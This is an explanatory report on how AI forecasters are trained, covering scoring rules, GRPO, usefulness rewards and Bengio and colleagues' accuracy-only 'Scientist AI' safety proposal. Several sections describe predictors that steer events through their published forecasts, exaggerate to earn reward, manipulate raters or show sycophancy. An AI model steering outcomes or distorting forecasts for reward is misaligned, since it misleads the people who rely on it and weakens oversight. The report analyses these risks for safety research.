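# Commercial and research pressure to reward AI forecasters for usefulness

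## Accuracy rewards and usefulness rewards

An AI forecaster is a language model, often with search tools, that gives probabilities for future events. A user might ask whether US consumer prices in March 2026 will be at least 4% higher than a year earlier, and the model answers with a probability, say 0.12, and usually some reasoning. Any general chatbot can do this. The strongest AI forecasters combine several models in a longer procedure. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), Cassi AI's system generates sub-questions and search queries, filters the results for relevance and recency, and collects forecasts from several models, then another model weighs their reasoning and produces the final probability. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) places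 both designs on one scale. At the bottom, the model forecasts immediately. Higher up, it searches, calls tools and takes notes in a loop, and each step depends on what the previous one found.

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found entries from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the strongest records in forecasting tournaments. The institute concedes that the human data in that comparison date from 2024, which is the main objection in *Not So Fast* (2026) by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work. More recent contests give similar results, however. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Summer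 2026 Metaculus Cup, including first, while the tournament was still running. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same platform. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within chance, down from 20 a year earlier. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

Most published methods train an AI forecaster on accuracy alone. Some AI safety researchers want to keep it that way, because a predictor that is never rewarded for the effects of its answers has less incentive to use them to influence events. But people pay for forecasts in order to make better decisions, which makes the profit or savings from those decisions a tempting training signal. This raises the questions of whether accuracy-only training lasts in practice and whether it would protect anyone if it did.

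### Scoring a forecast

A resolved question is a forecasting question whose answer is now known, so forecasts on it can be scored. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 7,000 resolved questions. One example asks whether the Trump administration would announce, before 1 March 2026, a suspension or end of the 50% tariffs on imports from India. The model is given only news published up to 15 January. A separate resolver, which is never shown the forecast, determines the answer from later news. A question about the past can therefore stand in for one about the future, as long as neither the model's input nor its training data contains information from after the cut-off.

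The most common score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. The usual reference point, in papers such as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), is 0.25, the score for answering 0.5 to every question.

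The squaring is what makes honesty pay. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.3 and the forecaster reports some probability p. Three times in ten the event happens and the penalty is (1 − p)². The other seven times it does not, and the penalty is p². The average penalty is therefore

0.3 × (1 − p)² + 0.7 × p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.3)²

No report can lower the 0.21, which reflects the uncertainty of the event. The second term is zero at p = 0.3 and grows as the report moves away from 0.3. Without the squaring, the average penalty would be 0.3 + 0.4p, so a forecaster who wanted a good score would report 0, even if they were sure the event had a real chance.

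| Reported probability (true chance 0.3) | Average Brier penalty | Average log penalty | Average unsquared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 1.64 | 0.66 |

A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster its best expected score when it reports the probability it believes. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The Brier score and the log score are both strictly proper. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, and the table shows it with the sign flipped, as a penalty. The two scores treat extreme forecasts differently. When an event happens, the Brier penalties for forecasts of 0.01 and 0.001 are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998. The log penalties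 are 4.6 and 6.9, and the log penalty for a forecast of exactly 0 is infinite. Turtel and colleagues therefore clip every forecast to between 0.001 and 0.999 before they score it.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About three in ten of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 30% come true. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being good. Of the 965 questions that Turtel and colleagues kept back for testing, 28.5% resolved "yes", so a program that answered 28.5% every time would have been perfectly calibrated on that set without telling likely events from unlikely ones. Its Brier score would have been about 0.20. To score well below that, a forecaster has to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. A proper score rewards both calibration and the ability to make this distinction.

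### From a score to a change in the model

A language model samples its answers, so asking it the same question eight times produces eight lines of reasoning and perhaps eight different probabilities. Reinforcement learning relies on this variation. The training program turns each answer's score into a reward (for the Brier score, by putting a minus sign in front), then adjusts the model's weights so that high-reward answers become more likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to one question and reinforces those whose rewards are above the group's average.

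Suppose a model answers one question four times, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. If the event does not happen, the rewards are −0.01, −0.04, −0.16 and −0.49, with an average of −0.175. GRPO reinforces the first three answers, most of all the 0.1, and suppresses the 0.7. If the event does happen, the 0.4 and the 0.7 score above average instead. A single question can therefore move the model away from the true probability, so training relies on thousands of questions. Over many questions like this one with a true chance of 0.3, the rewards differ from the group average by a mean of +0.015 for 0.1, +0.045 for both 0.2 and 0.4, and −0.105 for 0.7. The 0.2 and the 0.4 gain the most because they are closest to the true chance, and they gain equally because they are the same distance from it.

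Standard GRPO can undo this incentive with one extra step, which divides each margin by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread. In the example, the spread is wider when the event happens, so the division shrinks the margins more for that rarer outcome. The average margins become +0.24 for 0.1 and +0.18 for 0.4, so training now favors 0.1, although 0.4 is closer to the true probability. Turtel and colleagues use a variant without the division to preserve the scoring rule's incentive. A strictly proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee that training rewards honest forecasts, because the incentive also depends on how the scores are converted into weight updates.

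An accuracy reward is a training reward that depends only on the forecast and the outcome, through a proper scoring rule. Real systems also penalize procedural errors. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes a forecaster whose reward is the negative Brier score minus penalties for badly formatted answers and for calls to tools that do not exist. Because the Brier score is strictly proper, these penalties do not change which forecast is best, so it is reasonable to count this as an accuracy reward.

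Models can also learn through live training, in which they forecast events that are still open and receive the reward once those events resolve. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs this as a daily cycle. At 8 p.m. the system collects questions that should resolve the next day, and the model must search the web at least once before it answers. At 8:30 the next evening, the system looks up the results, fills in the missing rewards and updates the model. Information from the future cannot leak into the forecasts, because the events are still unresolved when the model answers. The drawback is the wait for results, which is tolerable for tomorrow's temperature in Dallas but much less so for an election two years away.

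### Rewards for what a forecast is worth

A usefulness reward depends on what someone gained by using the forecast, such as profit, avoided cost or customer approval. How the forecast leads to that gain makes a large difference, and there are three cases to distinguish.

Suppose a town sends out gritting lorries whenever the forecast chance of frost passes 20%. A night's gritting costs 1,000 dollars, and an untreated icy road costs 5,000. If the model's reward falls as the town's costs for the night rise, it is a decision-cost reward. Under this kind of reward, a fixed rule outside the model turns the forecast into an action, and the action does not change the event being forecast, just as gritting the roads does not affect whether there is frost.

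In a forecast-as-action reward, the model's stated probability is the action or the size of the bet. An investment fund might stake $70 of every $100 on an election result when the model outputs 0.7, and $20 when it outputs 0.2, then use the profit as the training reward. Any change in the probability changes the stake.

An effect reward depends on results that the forecast can change by influencing people or events. For example, a health agency might publish a model's flu forecasts and reward the model when hospital admissions stay low. An alarming forecast may lead people to get vaccinated, so the model can get a higher reward by exaggerating than by forecasting honestly. Customer ratings are also effect rewards, because a forecast can please or annoy the customer who rates it.

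Using a forecast to make a decision does not by itself make any of these a training reward. A decision layer is a separate rule or program that turns forecasts into actions and plays no part in training the forecaster. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used a simple one to test its finished models against prices on the prediction market Polymarket. When the model's probability was above the market price, the rule bought one share at that price plus a cent for costs. When it was below, the rule bet the other way. For example, if the model's probability was 0.70 and the price was 0.60, the rule would pay 61 cents for a share that returned a dollar if the event happened and nothing if it didn't. The paper reported the profits as results, but they were not used in training. If they had been, the same rule would have provided a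 decision-cost reward, assuming that one-share bets don't affect the events being forecast.

The safety proposal also requires consequence-invariant training, in which the real-world effects of the model's own answers never feed back into its updates. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) applies this requirement to the whole training process, not just the reward. Neither the training objective, the update rule, nor the choice among saved versions of the model may favour a predictor because of what follows from deploying its answers. The model may still predict those consequences.

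An accuracy reward on old resolved questions meets this condition because the event was over before the model answered. Live training may not meet it, because if someone publishes the forecast while the question is still open and people react to it, the forecast partly shapes the outcome used to score the model. So a developer can use an accuracy reward, such as a plain Brier score, and still fail to train in a consequence-invariant way.

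### Two meanings of "outcome-based"

Forecasting papers and safety papers often use the term "outcome-based" training to mean different things. To forecasters, the outcome is how the event turned out. The 2025 paper by Turtel and colleagues has "outcome-based" in its title, and its basic reward is the negative Brier score. Han and colleagues use the term in the same sense. Forecasters contrast this kind of reward with one for good reasoning. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) argues for rewarding reasoning because a lucky guess may turn out correct and a well-supported forecast wrong, which makes the event a noisy measure of how well the model reasoned.

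In safety writing, the outcome is often something that the model brings about. Ought, an AI research organisation, describes outcome-based systems in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) as ones that developers optimise end to end and supervise by their final results. Its example (under *The spectrum*) is a business adviser with a usefulness reward, which learns from the resulting returns how to make trades, launch products and hire people. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) describes the standard worry that such training may teach an agent to corrupt the feedback it receives, for instance by changing what its users want. Bengio and colleagues use "outcomes" in this sense when they warn against training that optimises for "downstream outcomes".

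Read literally, Ought's description also covers a forecaster trained on Brier scores, since the score supervises a final result. The worry about influence applies less easily to this forecaster, because a model that learns from last January's tariff news can't affect those tariffs, while the business adviser is rewarded for changing what happens to the business. This report therefore calls the forecaster's reward an "accuracy reward" and the adviser's a "usefulness reward".

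## Why accuracy-only training is proposed as a safeguard

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and the scientific director of the AI safety organisation LawZero, has made the fullest argument for training a predictor on accuracy alone. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warned against the race to build general-purpose AI agents and proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts instead of acting. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues developed the idea into a formal argument centred on a theorem about the predictor.

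Their predictor handles a wider range of questions than an AI forecaster. It gives a probability for any plain-language statement that is either true or false, about the past or the future. It is trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities reached by starting with broad initial beliefs and updating them on a fixed body of evidence. They call a predictor honest when its answers approximate these probabilities and are not influenced by any preference about the answers' effects. An honest predictor can still be wrong, for instance because the evidence is thin. Training a forecaster on its Brier score for old resolved questions also pushes its answers toward these probabilities, although the score can only check questions with known answers.

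### Predicting an effect and aiming for one

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, where readers see the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. A good forecaster can work out that printing 10% would leave most depositors calm and that printing 90% would empty the bank. This is ordinary prediction, like predicting how markets will react to a central banker's speech. The problem arises if the forecaster then chooses between 10% and 90% according to which result it prefers or is rewarded for.

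The safety case depends on keeping these two steps apart. An honest predictor can model schemers and liars, and can forecast the effects of its own published answers, as long as none of this gives it a reason to favour one answer over another. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compares such a predictor to a weather model that doesn't care what the weather is.

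Bengio and colleagues doubt that today's chatbots keep the steps apart. Language models first learn to imitate human writing, which may teach them human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward answers that human evaluators approve of, so the models are rewarded for their effect on people. One visible result is sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. Either stage could give a model goals that nobody intended.

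### What the training rule forbids

Consequence-invariant training bans feedback based on the effects of a model's answers, whether those effects are real or ones a developer merely predicts or hopes for. The newspaper's developer would break this rule by giving the model a bonus whenever a simulation shows its forecast calming depositors, even though the aim is benign and no real depositor has seen the forecast. A developer would also break it by publishing forecasts from ten versions of a model and keeping the version whose published forecasts score best.

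The rule allows the developer to train a predictor to accurately answer questions about consequences, such as "Will there be a run if the newspaper prints 90%?" The developer may also record what happened after publication and use it as ordinary evidence when training a later predictor, but may not use those events to reward the predictor that helped to cause them.

Bengio and colleagues also state the rule as a symmetry. If the evidence makes two futures equally likely, and their labels are swapped while the past stays the same, training should treat a predictor and its relabelled version identically. A reward for bringing about one of the two futures breaks this symmetry, because swapping the labels changes which predictor gets the reward.

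One of their examples shows why accuracy alone doesn't stop a predictor from steering outcomes. A counter on a number line moves one step left or right each turn. If the published probability of a move right is between 25% and 75%, it becomes the true probability, so every forecast in that range is correct. A predictor could publish 75% whenever the counter is below +10 and 25% whenever it is above, which would drive the counter to +10 while the predictor remained perfectly calibrated. A predictor that treats left and right symmetrically can't do this. Swapping left and right turns a pull towards +10 into a pull towards −10, so it must pull equally towards both.

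The protection is incomplete, because a predictor that steers the counter to zero still passes the test, since zero is its own mirror image. The strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse. They also concede that an outsider could hardly verify the property by watching a model's answers.

### Where the goals go

A useful system still needs goals, and the Scientist AI design puts them in the scaffold, which is ordinary program code that people can read and audit. The scaffold decides which questions to ask the predictor and what to do with the answers.

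Before releasing an answer, the scaffold runs a check called the guardrail. It uses the predictor to estimate how likely a named harm is if the answer is released and if it is withheld. If release would raise the risk by more than a set amount, the scaffold withholds the answer. This decision is based on consequences, but it follows a written criterion, and the result is never used to train the predictor.

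In the bank example, suppose that forecasts of 10% and 90% would each be correct once printed. Accuracy then gives no reason to prefer either one. Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold pick the forecast with the lower predicted harm, so the newspaper would print 10%. This is still choosing an answer for its consequences, but an auditor can find the line of code that makes the choice.

The design also uses a preparatory program to label most training text as something that a particular person or organisation said. For example, the predictor learns that the claim "the Earth accelerates upward" appeared on the Flat Earth Society's website in 2025, rather than learning it as a fact, and must judge separately whether it is true. The aim is for the predictor to learn that people boast, scheme and lie without learning to do so itself. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the whole approach only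 requires changes to the training objective and the data processing.

Accuracy-only training doesn't prevent anyone from building an agent around the predictor, a limit that Bengio and colleagues state in their abstract. A scaffold could query the predictor for the likely profit from each of a thousand possible trades and carry out the best one. The combined system would then pursue profit even though the predictor does not. The guarantee from Bengio and colleagues doesn't cover the safety of such agents, deliberate misuse, or interactions between several predictors.

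### What the theorem proves

Training produces many imperfect predictors before it produces an honest one. The theorem sets an upper bound on the chance that the predictor at any given step is dangerous.

The designers name a harmful event, such as the AI system escaping human oversight. They then compare the probability of that event if the system releases the predictor's answers through the guardrail with its probability if the system never answers. The comparison uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p, so a rise from 1% to 2% counts as about 0.7. A predictor is dangerous if releasing its answers raises the log-odds of the event by more than a limit the designers choose.

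Next, sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the honest target. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. Let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. The theorem is

probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

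If no more than one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that share by no more than a thousand, the risk is at most one in a million. The proof is short. After training, the dangerous share of every band is at most the product of these two limits, so the average across bands is too. The hard part is showing that both limits are small, and Bengio and colleagues offer informal arguments for this.

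The argument about R is that serious harm requires coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 healthy users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 risky messages to each of them, always in the dangerous direction. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 10 to the power of −20,000. This calculation is an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

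A predictor's errors often share a cause, however, so independence is a poor assumption. A predictor that underrates the harm of emotional dependence, for example, will probably misjudge thousands of messages in the same way, without any coordination between the errors. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of how rare harmful errors are can fail if those errors lie along directions in which predictors commonly err.

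Proponents argue that C should be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that favours dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if they shared some feature that it does reward. The safety case therefore uses the training rule to show that a small C is plausible, but the rule doesn't prove that C is small.

Nobody can compute either number directly. R describes untrained networks that happen to score as well as trained ones, and drawing networks at random will almost never produce one. Bengio and colleagues suggest using sampling methods from statistical physics and searching for dangerous predictors with similar losses. Finding many would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none would not confirm it.

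Even a tiny C × R would not rule out other harms. The theorem doesn't cover errors caused by missing data or limited computing power. It also measures danger using the ideal posterior, so it doesn't count hazards that the evidence doesn't reveal. The wider argument assumes that the ideal posterior would be safe behind the guardrail, but many answers that each pass the check could add up to a large effect.

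More basically, the theorem does not cover today's AI forecasters because developers build them by fine-tuning pretrained language models. The Scientist AI predictor must learn only from the specially labelled data, so it cannot start from such a model. A forecaster built on a chatbot may inherit imitated human drives and a habit of pleasing people. Fine-tuning it on Brier scores adds no reward for steering events, but the theorem does not guarantee that this training removes existing tendencies. Bengio and colleagues suggest retraining existing language models with their objective to gather evidence on whether the approach helps. Whether a model trained on outcomes comes to pursue them internally is a separate question.

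### Criticism and replies

*Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, examines how policies that fit the same historical data equally well may diverge after training. For example, a forecaster that ignores its own influence and one that exploits it could give identical answers about last year's events, because neither could affect those events. Their answers would differ only once people started to act on their forecasts.

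In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) answers this kind of worry by arguing that agentic predictors make up an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors. The 2026 design adds direct training on questions about the effects of publishing an answer, so the data now at least partly constrains that behaviour. The rarity argument is the weaker reply, because a single short rule, such as "give the answer that will score best", can generate thousands of coordinated answers. Counting those answers one by one may greatly overstate how hard it is for training to find the rule.

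The 2025 paper also described Scientist AI as having no situational awareness and no persistent goals. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* objected that a powerful enough system would form hypotheses about itself, and something equivalent to goals could arise wherever its model of the world failed to match reality. The 2026 paper effectively accepts the point about self-knowledge, since its predictor must forecast the effects of its own answers. Its defence relies on how the predictor is trained and on its keeping no memory between questions, which makes a long-running plan harder to sustain.

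Other objections concern usefulness. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, another LessWrong post about the 2025 proposal, points out that a system asked how to cure cancer might recommend building an agent to do it. The 2026 predictor only gives probabilities, so a person or another program would have to propose that plan, and the guardrail could reject it. But if a user wants to build the agent anyway, that is the kind of misuse Bengio and colleagues exclude.

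The same post argues that a system can't learn what causes what from correlations alone, so laboratories whose AI can experiment will stay ahead. A commenter replied that simple assumptions, such as causes coming before their effects, help a good deal. Bengio and colleagues answer that the scaffold can search databases, run simulations and pass the results to the predictor as evidence, but they leave the design of such a system to future work. The objection is probably weaker for forecasting than for laboratory science, because good human forecasters also work mainly by reading.

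### When a forecast makes itself true

Proper scoring rules normally assume that the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) finds the assumption stated explicitly in a paper by McCarthy from 1956. The newspaper's bank forecast violates it. Oesterheld and colleagues suppose that after the newspaper prints a probability p, the true chance of a run becomes

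p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

Applying the Brier score to this formula gives the following penalties.

| Printed forecast | Chance of a run once printed | Average Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.078 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.240 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.090 |
| 1.00 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

Three of these forecasts are honest, because the printed probability matches the chance that follows (10%, 60% and 90%), but none of them gets the best score. A forecaster trained to minimise the Brier penalty should announce that a run is certain, which raises the true chance to 94.6%. The score rewards the bank's failure only because near-certain events are easier to score well on. Even if the forecaster were restricted to honest answers, the score would not favour a 10% chance of a run over a 90% chance, since both carry a penalty of 0.090.

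The problem can arise even without panic and with only one honest answer. Suppose that each percentage point added to a forecast raises the true chance by only 0.2 points, and that 12.5% is the single honest forecast. That forecast receives an average penalty of 0.109. A forecast of 0 lowers the true chance to 10% and receives an average penalty of 0.100, so the forecaster gets a lower penalty by understating the risk. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper score has cases like this. They also show that, if the influence of forecasts varies smoothly and without special structure, a best-scoring forecast strictly between the extremes is almost never honest.

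The errors can be substantial. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the probabilities it produced. The simulations used simple, randomly chosen patterns of influence, so this average is weak evidence of how often real forecasts would go wrong.

Changing the scoring rule helps only in limited cases. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a scoring rule can bring the highest-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired, if there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect events. But such a rule must reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, which they compare to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.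 *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that strictly proper scoring rules fail to deter manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that does deter it in a model with audits.

Changing how the model learns from its score is more promising. In one kind of update, the training program treats the outcome as fixed and moves the forecast towards the number that would have scored better. If the newspaper printed a 40% chance of a run and there was no run, the forecast moves down. The update does not reward the model for having prevented the run. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, this kind of training settles on honest forecasts.

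Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO, by contrast, try out answers and reinforce those that score well, whatever the reason. If forecasts of 100% score well because they cause runs, training reinforces them. But in live training with GRPO, the answers in a group can be scored against the same result, and if the newspaper prints only one of them, the others had no influence on that result. This weakens the incentive to make forecasts that cause runs, but doesn't remove it.

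Choosing between models can bring back the incentive to influence events. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that a search over training methods, judged by accumulated scores, would select methods that exploit the model's influence, even if each update treated events as fixed. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues also apply their rule when choosing which saved version to keep.

Retraining on later events is less dangerous, but it can still affect the outcome. Each new version of the bank forecaster might learn how often runs followed its predecessor's forecasts and publish that frequency as its own forecast. Under the formula above, a first forecast below 60% would then lead the series towards 10%, and one above 60% would lead it towards 90%. The forecasts at both endpoints would be accurate and no version would have gained anything by steering events, but the first forecast would still determine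 whether the bank was likely to survive.

### Two separate conditions

The safeguard therefore needs a strictly proper score and a training process in which the model receives no reward through the effects of its deployed answers. The table shows what happens when one or both are missing.

| Reward | No feedback from deployed answers | Feedback from deployed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly proper score | Brier score on old resolved questions. Honest forecasts score best, and influence earns nothing. | Brier score on published forecasts of open events. A forecast that makes itself true can beat an honest one. |
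| Other reward | Unsquared gap on old resolved questions. The model learns to report 0 when it believes 30%, but influence earns nothing. | Customer ratings. The model can gain by pleasing or manipulating the people who rate it. |

The scoring formula is easy to inspect, but feedback is harder to rule out because it depends on who sees the forecasts, whether they can affect the event, and what the developer does with the results. Feedback is of little concern for some live questions, such as tomorrow's temperature in Dallas, which no forecast will change. But a published forecast of a bank run, an election or a share price reaches people whose decisions help determine the result. A developer who trains on such questions would have to keep the forecasts private until the questions resolve or leave published forecasts out of training.

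## Whether useful forecasts need a usefulness reward: the theory

A developer who keeps the effects of forecasts out of training gives up the most direct way to teach a model to be useful. How much usefulness is lost depends on the decision the forecast informs. For a large class of decisions, users need only an accurate probability, and a reward based on one user's gains can make the forecasts worse for everyone else.

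### One probability for users with different costs

Suppose the owner of a riverside shop can spend $20,000 on barriers that prevent all flood damage. Without them, a flood would do $100,000 of damage. If the chance of a flood is 0.3, doing nothing costs $30,000 on average, so the owner should buy the barriers. They are worth buying whenever the chance is above $20,000/$100,000, or 0.2. *Weighted Brier Score* (Zhu, Zheng and Chan, 2024) gives the general formula for this threshold as a/(a + b), where a is the cost of acting needlessly and b is the extra cost of failing to act when it was necessary. For the shop, a is $20,000 and b is $80,000, because a flood costs an unprotected owner $100,000 but preventing the damage would have cost $20,000.

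The forecaster doesn't need to know any of this. A neighbour whose barriers cost 50 can use the same forecast with a threshold of 0.5. In a medical example from Zhu and colleagues, a young cancer patient might choose surgery at a 10% risk of progression and an older patient only at 20%. A predicted risk of 15% then points to surgery for the young patient and a more conservative treatment for the older one.

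Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, restate the standard result that users of a calibrated forecast do best by acting when it exceeds their own cost threshold. They can treat a forecast of 0.3 as a 30% chance, and no other rule based on the same forecasts gives them a lower average cost.

Calibration alone doesn't keep costs down, though. Suppose the flood risk is 0.05 on half of all days and 0.52 on the other half. A constant forecast of 0.285 is calibrated, but an owner who follows it pays 20 for protection every day. If the forecaster can distinguish the two kinds of day, the owner can skip protection on the safer ones, which lowers the average cost to 12.5.

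Users can also correct for poor calibration. If floods happen only half as often as the model predicts, the owner can act at a predicted probability of 0.4 instead of 0.2. Flores and colleagues cite earlier work showing that picking the best threshold amounts to recalibrating the forecasts. Neither correction requires changing the training reward.

### The Brier score as an average of decision costs

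The Brier score already measures usefulness, averaged over many possible users. If t is a user's threshold and losses are measured as a share of the possible damage, a user who fails to act before the event loses 1 − t compared with perfect foresight (for the shop, 80 out of 100), and a user who acts needlessly loses t (20 out of 100). Suppose many users read the same forecast p, their thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each user acts if p is at least t.

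If the event happens, everyone with a threshold above p has failed to act. Their losses fall in a straight line from 1 − p, for thresholds just above p, to 0 for a threshold of 1. The average loss over all users is the area of the triangle under that line:

(1 − p)²/2

If the event doesn't happen, everyone with a threshold up to p has acted needlessly. Their losses rise in a straight line from 0 to p, so the average is

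p²/2

Both equal half the Brier score. Flores and colleagues omit the factor of one half from their version of the theorem, but this doesn't change how forecasters rank.

The derivation also shows why the score squares the error. Suppose the true chance is 0.3 and the forecast is 0.5. Users with thresholds below 0.3 or above 0.5 make the same choice they would with a forecast of 0.3. Those in between act when they shouldn't, and each loses on average the difference between their threshold and 0.3. A larger error misleads more users and raises their average loss, so the total loss grows with the square of the error.

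Schervish proved a general version in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). Apart from some technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events is an average of these losses under some weighting of the thresholds. Conversely, every such weighting gives a proper scoring rule.

| Score | Weight on threshold t | Users who count most |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | Equal | All thresholds count equally |
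| Log | 1/(t(1 − t)) | Users with thresholds near 0 or 1 |
| Beta(2,8) | Proportional to t(1 − t)⁷ | Users with fairly low thresholds, especially near 1/8 |
| Cost at one threshold | All on that threshold | Users with exactly that threshold |

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out that the log weight grows without limit near 0 and 1. At a threshold of 0.01, it is about 25 times the weight at 0.5. This is why the log score distinguishes so sharply between forecasts of 0.01 and 0.001. The difference affects only users with thresholds between those two numbers, such as a dam operator who would act on a chance of 1 in 200.

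Beta(2,8) belongs to a family of scores that Buja, Stuetzle and Shen use in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (2005) to concentrate the weight around a chosen threshold. Beta(1,1), from the same family, is the Brier score up to a constant factor. Zhu and colleagues suggest Beta(2,8) for a population in which missing a case is typically about seven times as harmful as treating someone needlessly. Turtel and colleagues have used Beta(2,8) as a training reward for a language model.

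A developer can therefore adapt an accuracy reward to customers' decisions and keep the incentive for honest forecasts. Zhu and colleagues state that strict properness requires a positive weight at essentially every threshold. Flores and colleagues propose an evaluation score that doesn't meet this condition. In response to the complaint that the ordinary Brier score counts thresholds no doctor would use, their version averages only over plausible ones, such as 5% to 20%. If used as a training reward, it would give a model no incentive to distinguish a 30% risk from a 95% risk. Adding a small share of the ordinary Brier score would restore that incentive.

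In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017), the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein concludes from Schervish's theorem that the right score depends on the decisions a person expects to face. His example is someone who gives rain a 0.3 chance before knowing whether they will be deciding about an umbrella, a drive or a bet. The choice of score can change which forecaster looks better. In one case in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), the Brier and log scores rank two sets of forecasts in opposite orders.

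### A flood forecast under three rewards

The shop example shows how an honest forecast scores under each kind of usefulness reward. The true chance of a flood is still 0.3, and the owner puts up the barriers when the forecast is at least 0.2.

Under a decision-cost reward, the model earns more when the owner pays less. Any forecast of 0.2 or above leads to protection and a cost of 20, while any lower forecast leads to an average cost of 30. Forecasts of 0.3 and 0.95 therefore earn the same reward. This is the single-threshold score from the table above, which is proper but not strictly proper, so it neither rewards nor discourages this exaggeration. A forecast of 0.95 would hurt the neighbour who acts at 0.5, because they would spend 50 to avoid an average loss of 30.

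For a forecast-as-action reward, suppose a program puts up the barriers with probability p, where p is the forecast. The average cost is

20p + 30(1 − p) = 30 − 10p

An honest forecast of 0.3 has an average cost of 27 and a forecast of 1 has an average cost of 20, so training pushes the model towards 1. If the true chance were 0.1, a forecast of p would have an average cost of 10 + 10p, and training would push the model towards 0. The forecasts would end up showing only whether the risk is above or below 0.2.

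The same problem affects any reward that is linear in the forecast. *From Prediction to Decision* (Golgoon, Domeniconi and colleagues, 2026) notes this about its own reward for a bank's fraud model. But some forecast-as-action rewards favour honesty. If a bettor splits a fixed sum between "yes" and "no" in proportion to the forecast, and the reward is the logarithm of the payout, that reward equals the log score plus a term that the forecast can't change.

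The effect reward needs a different example, in which the owner acts only when the forecast is at least 0.4, and acting means paying 5 to clear a blocked channel. Clearing it cuts the chance of a flood from 0.3 to 0.1, but a flood would still do 100 of damage. An honest forecast of 0.3 leads to no action and an average cost of 30. A forecast of 0.4 gets the channel cleared, for an average cost of 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 15, so the model earns more by exaggerating.

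| Reward | Average cost after an honest 0.3 | Another forecast | Average cost after that forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-cost | 20 | 0.95 | 20 |
| Forecast-as-action | 27 | 1 | 20 |
| Effect (changed story) | 30 | 0.4 | 15 |

The reward looks attractive in the last case because the exaggeration helps the owner, but the same reward would favour any forecast that led to a cheaper result, accurate or not. The owner might also learn to discount the forecasts, and the model would then have to exaggerate more.

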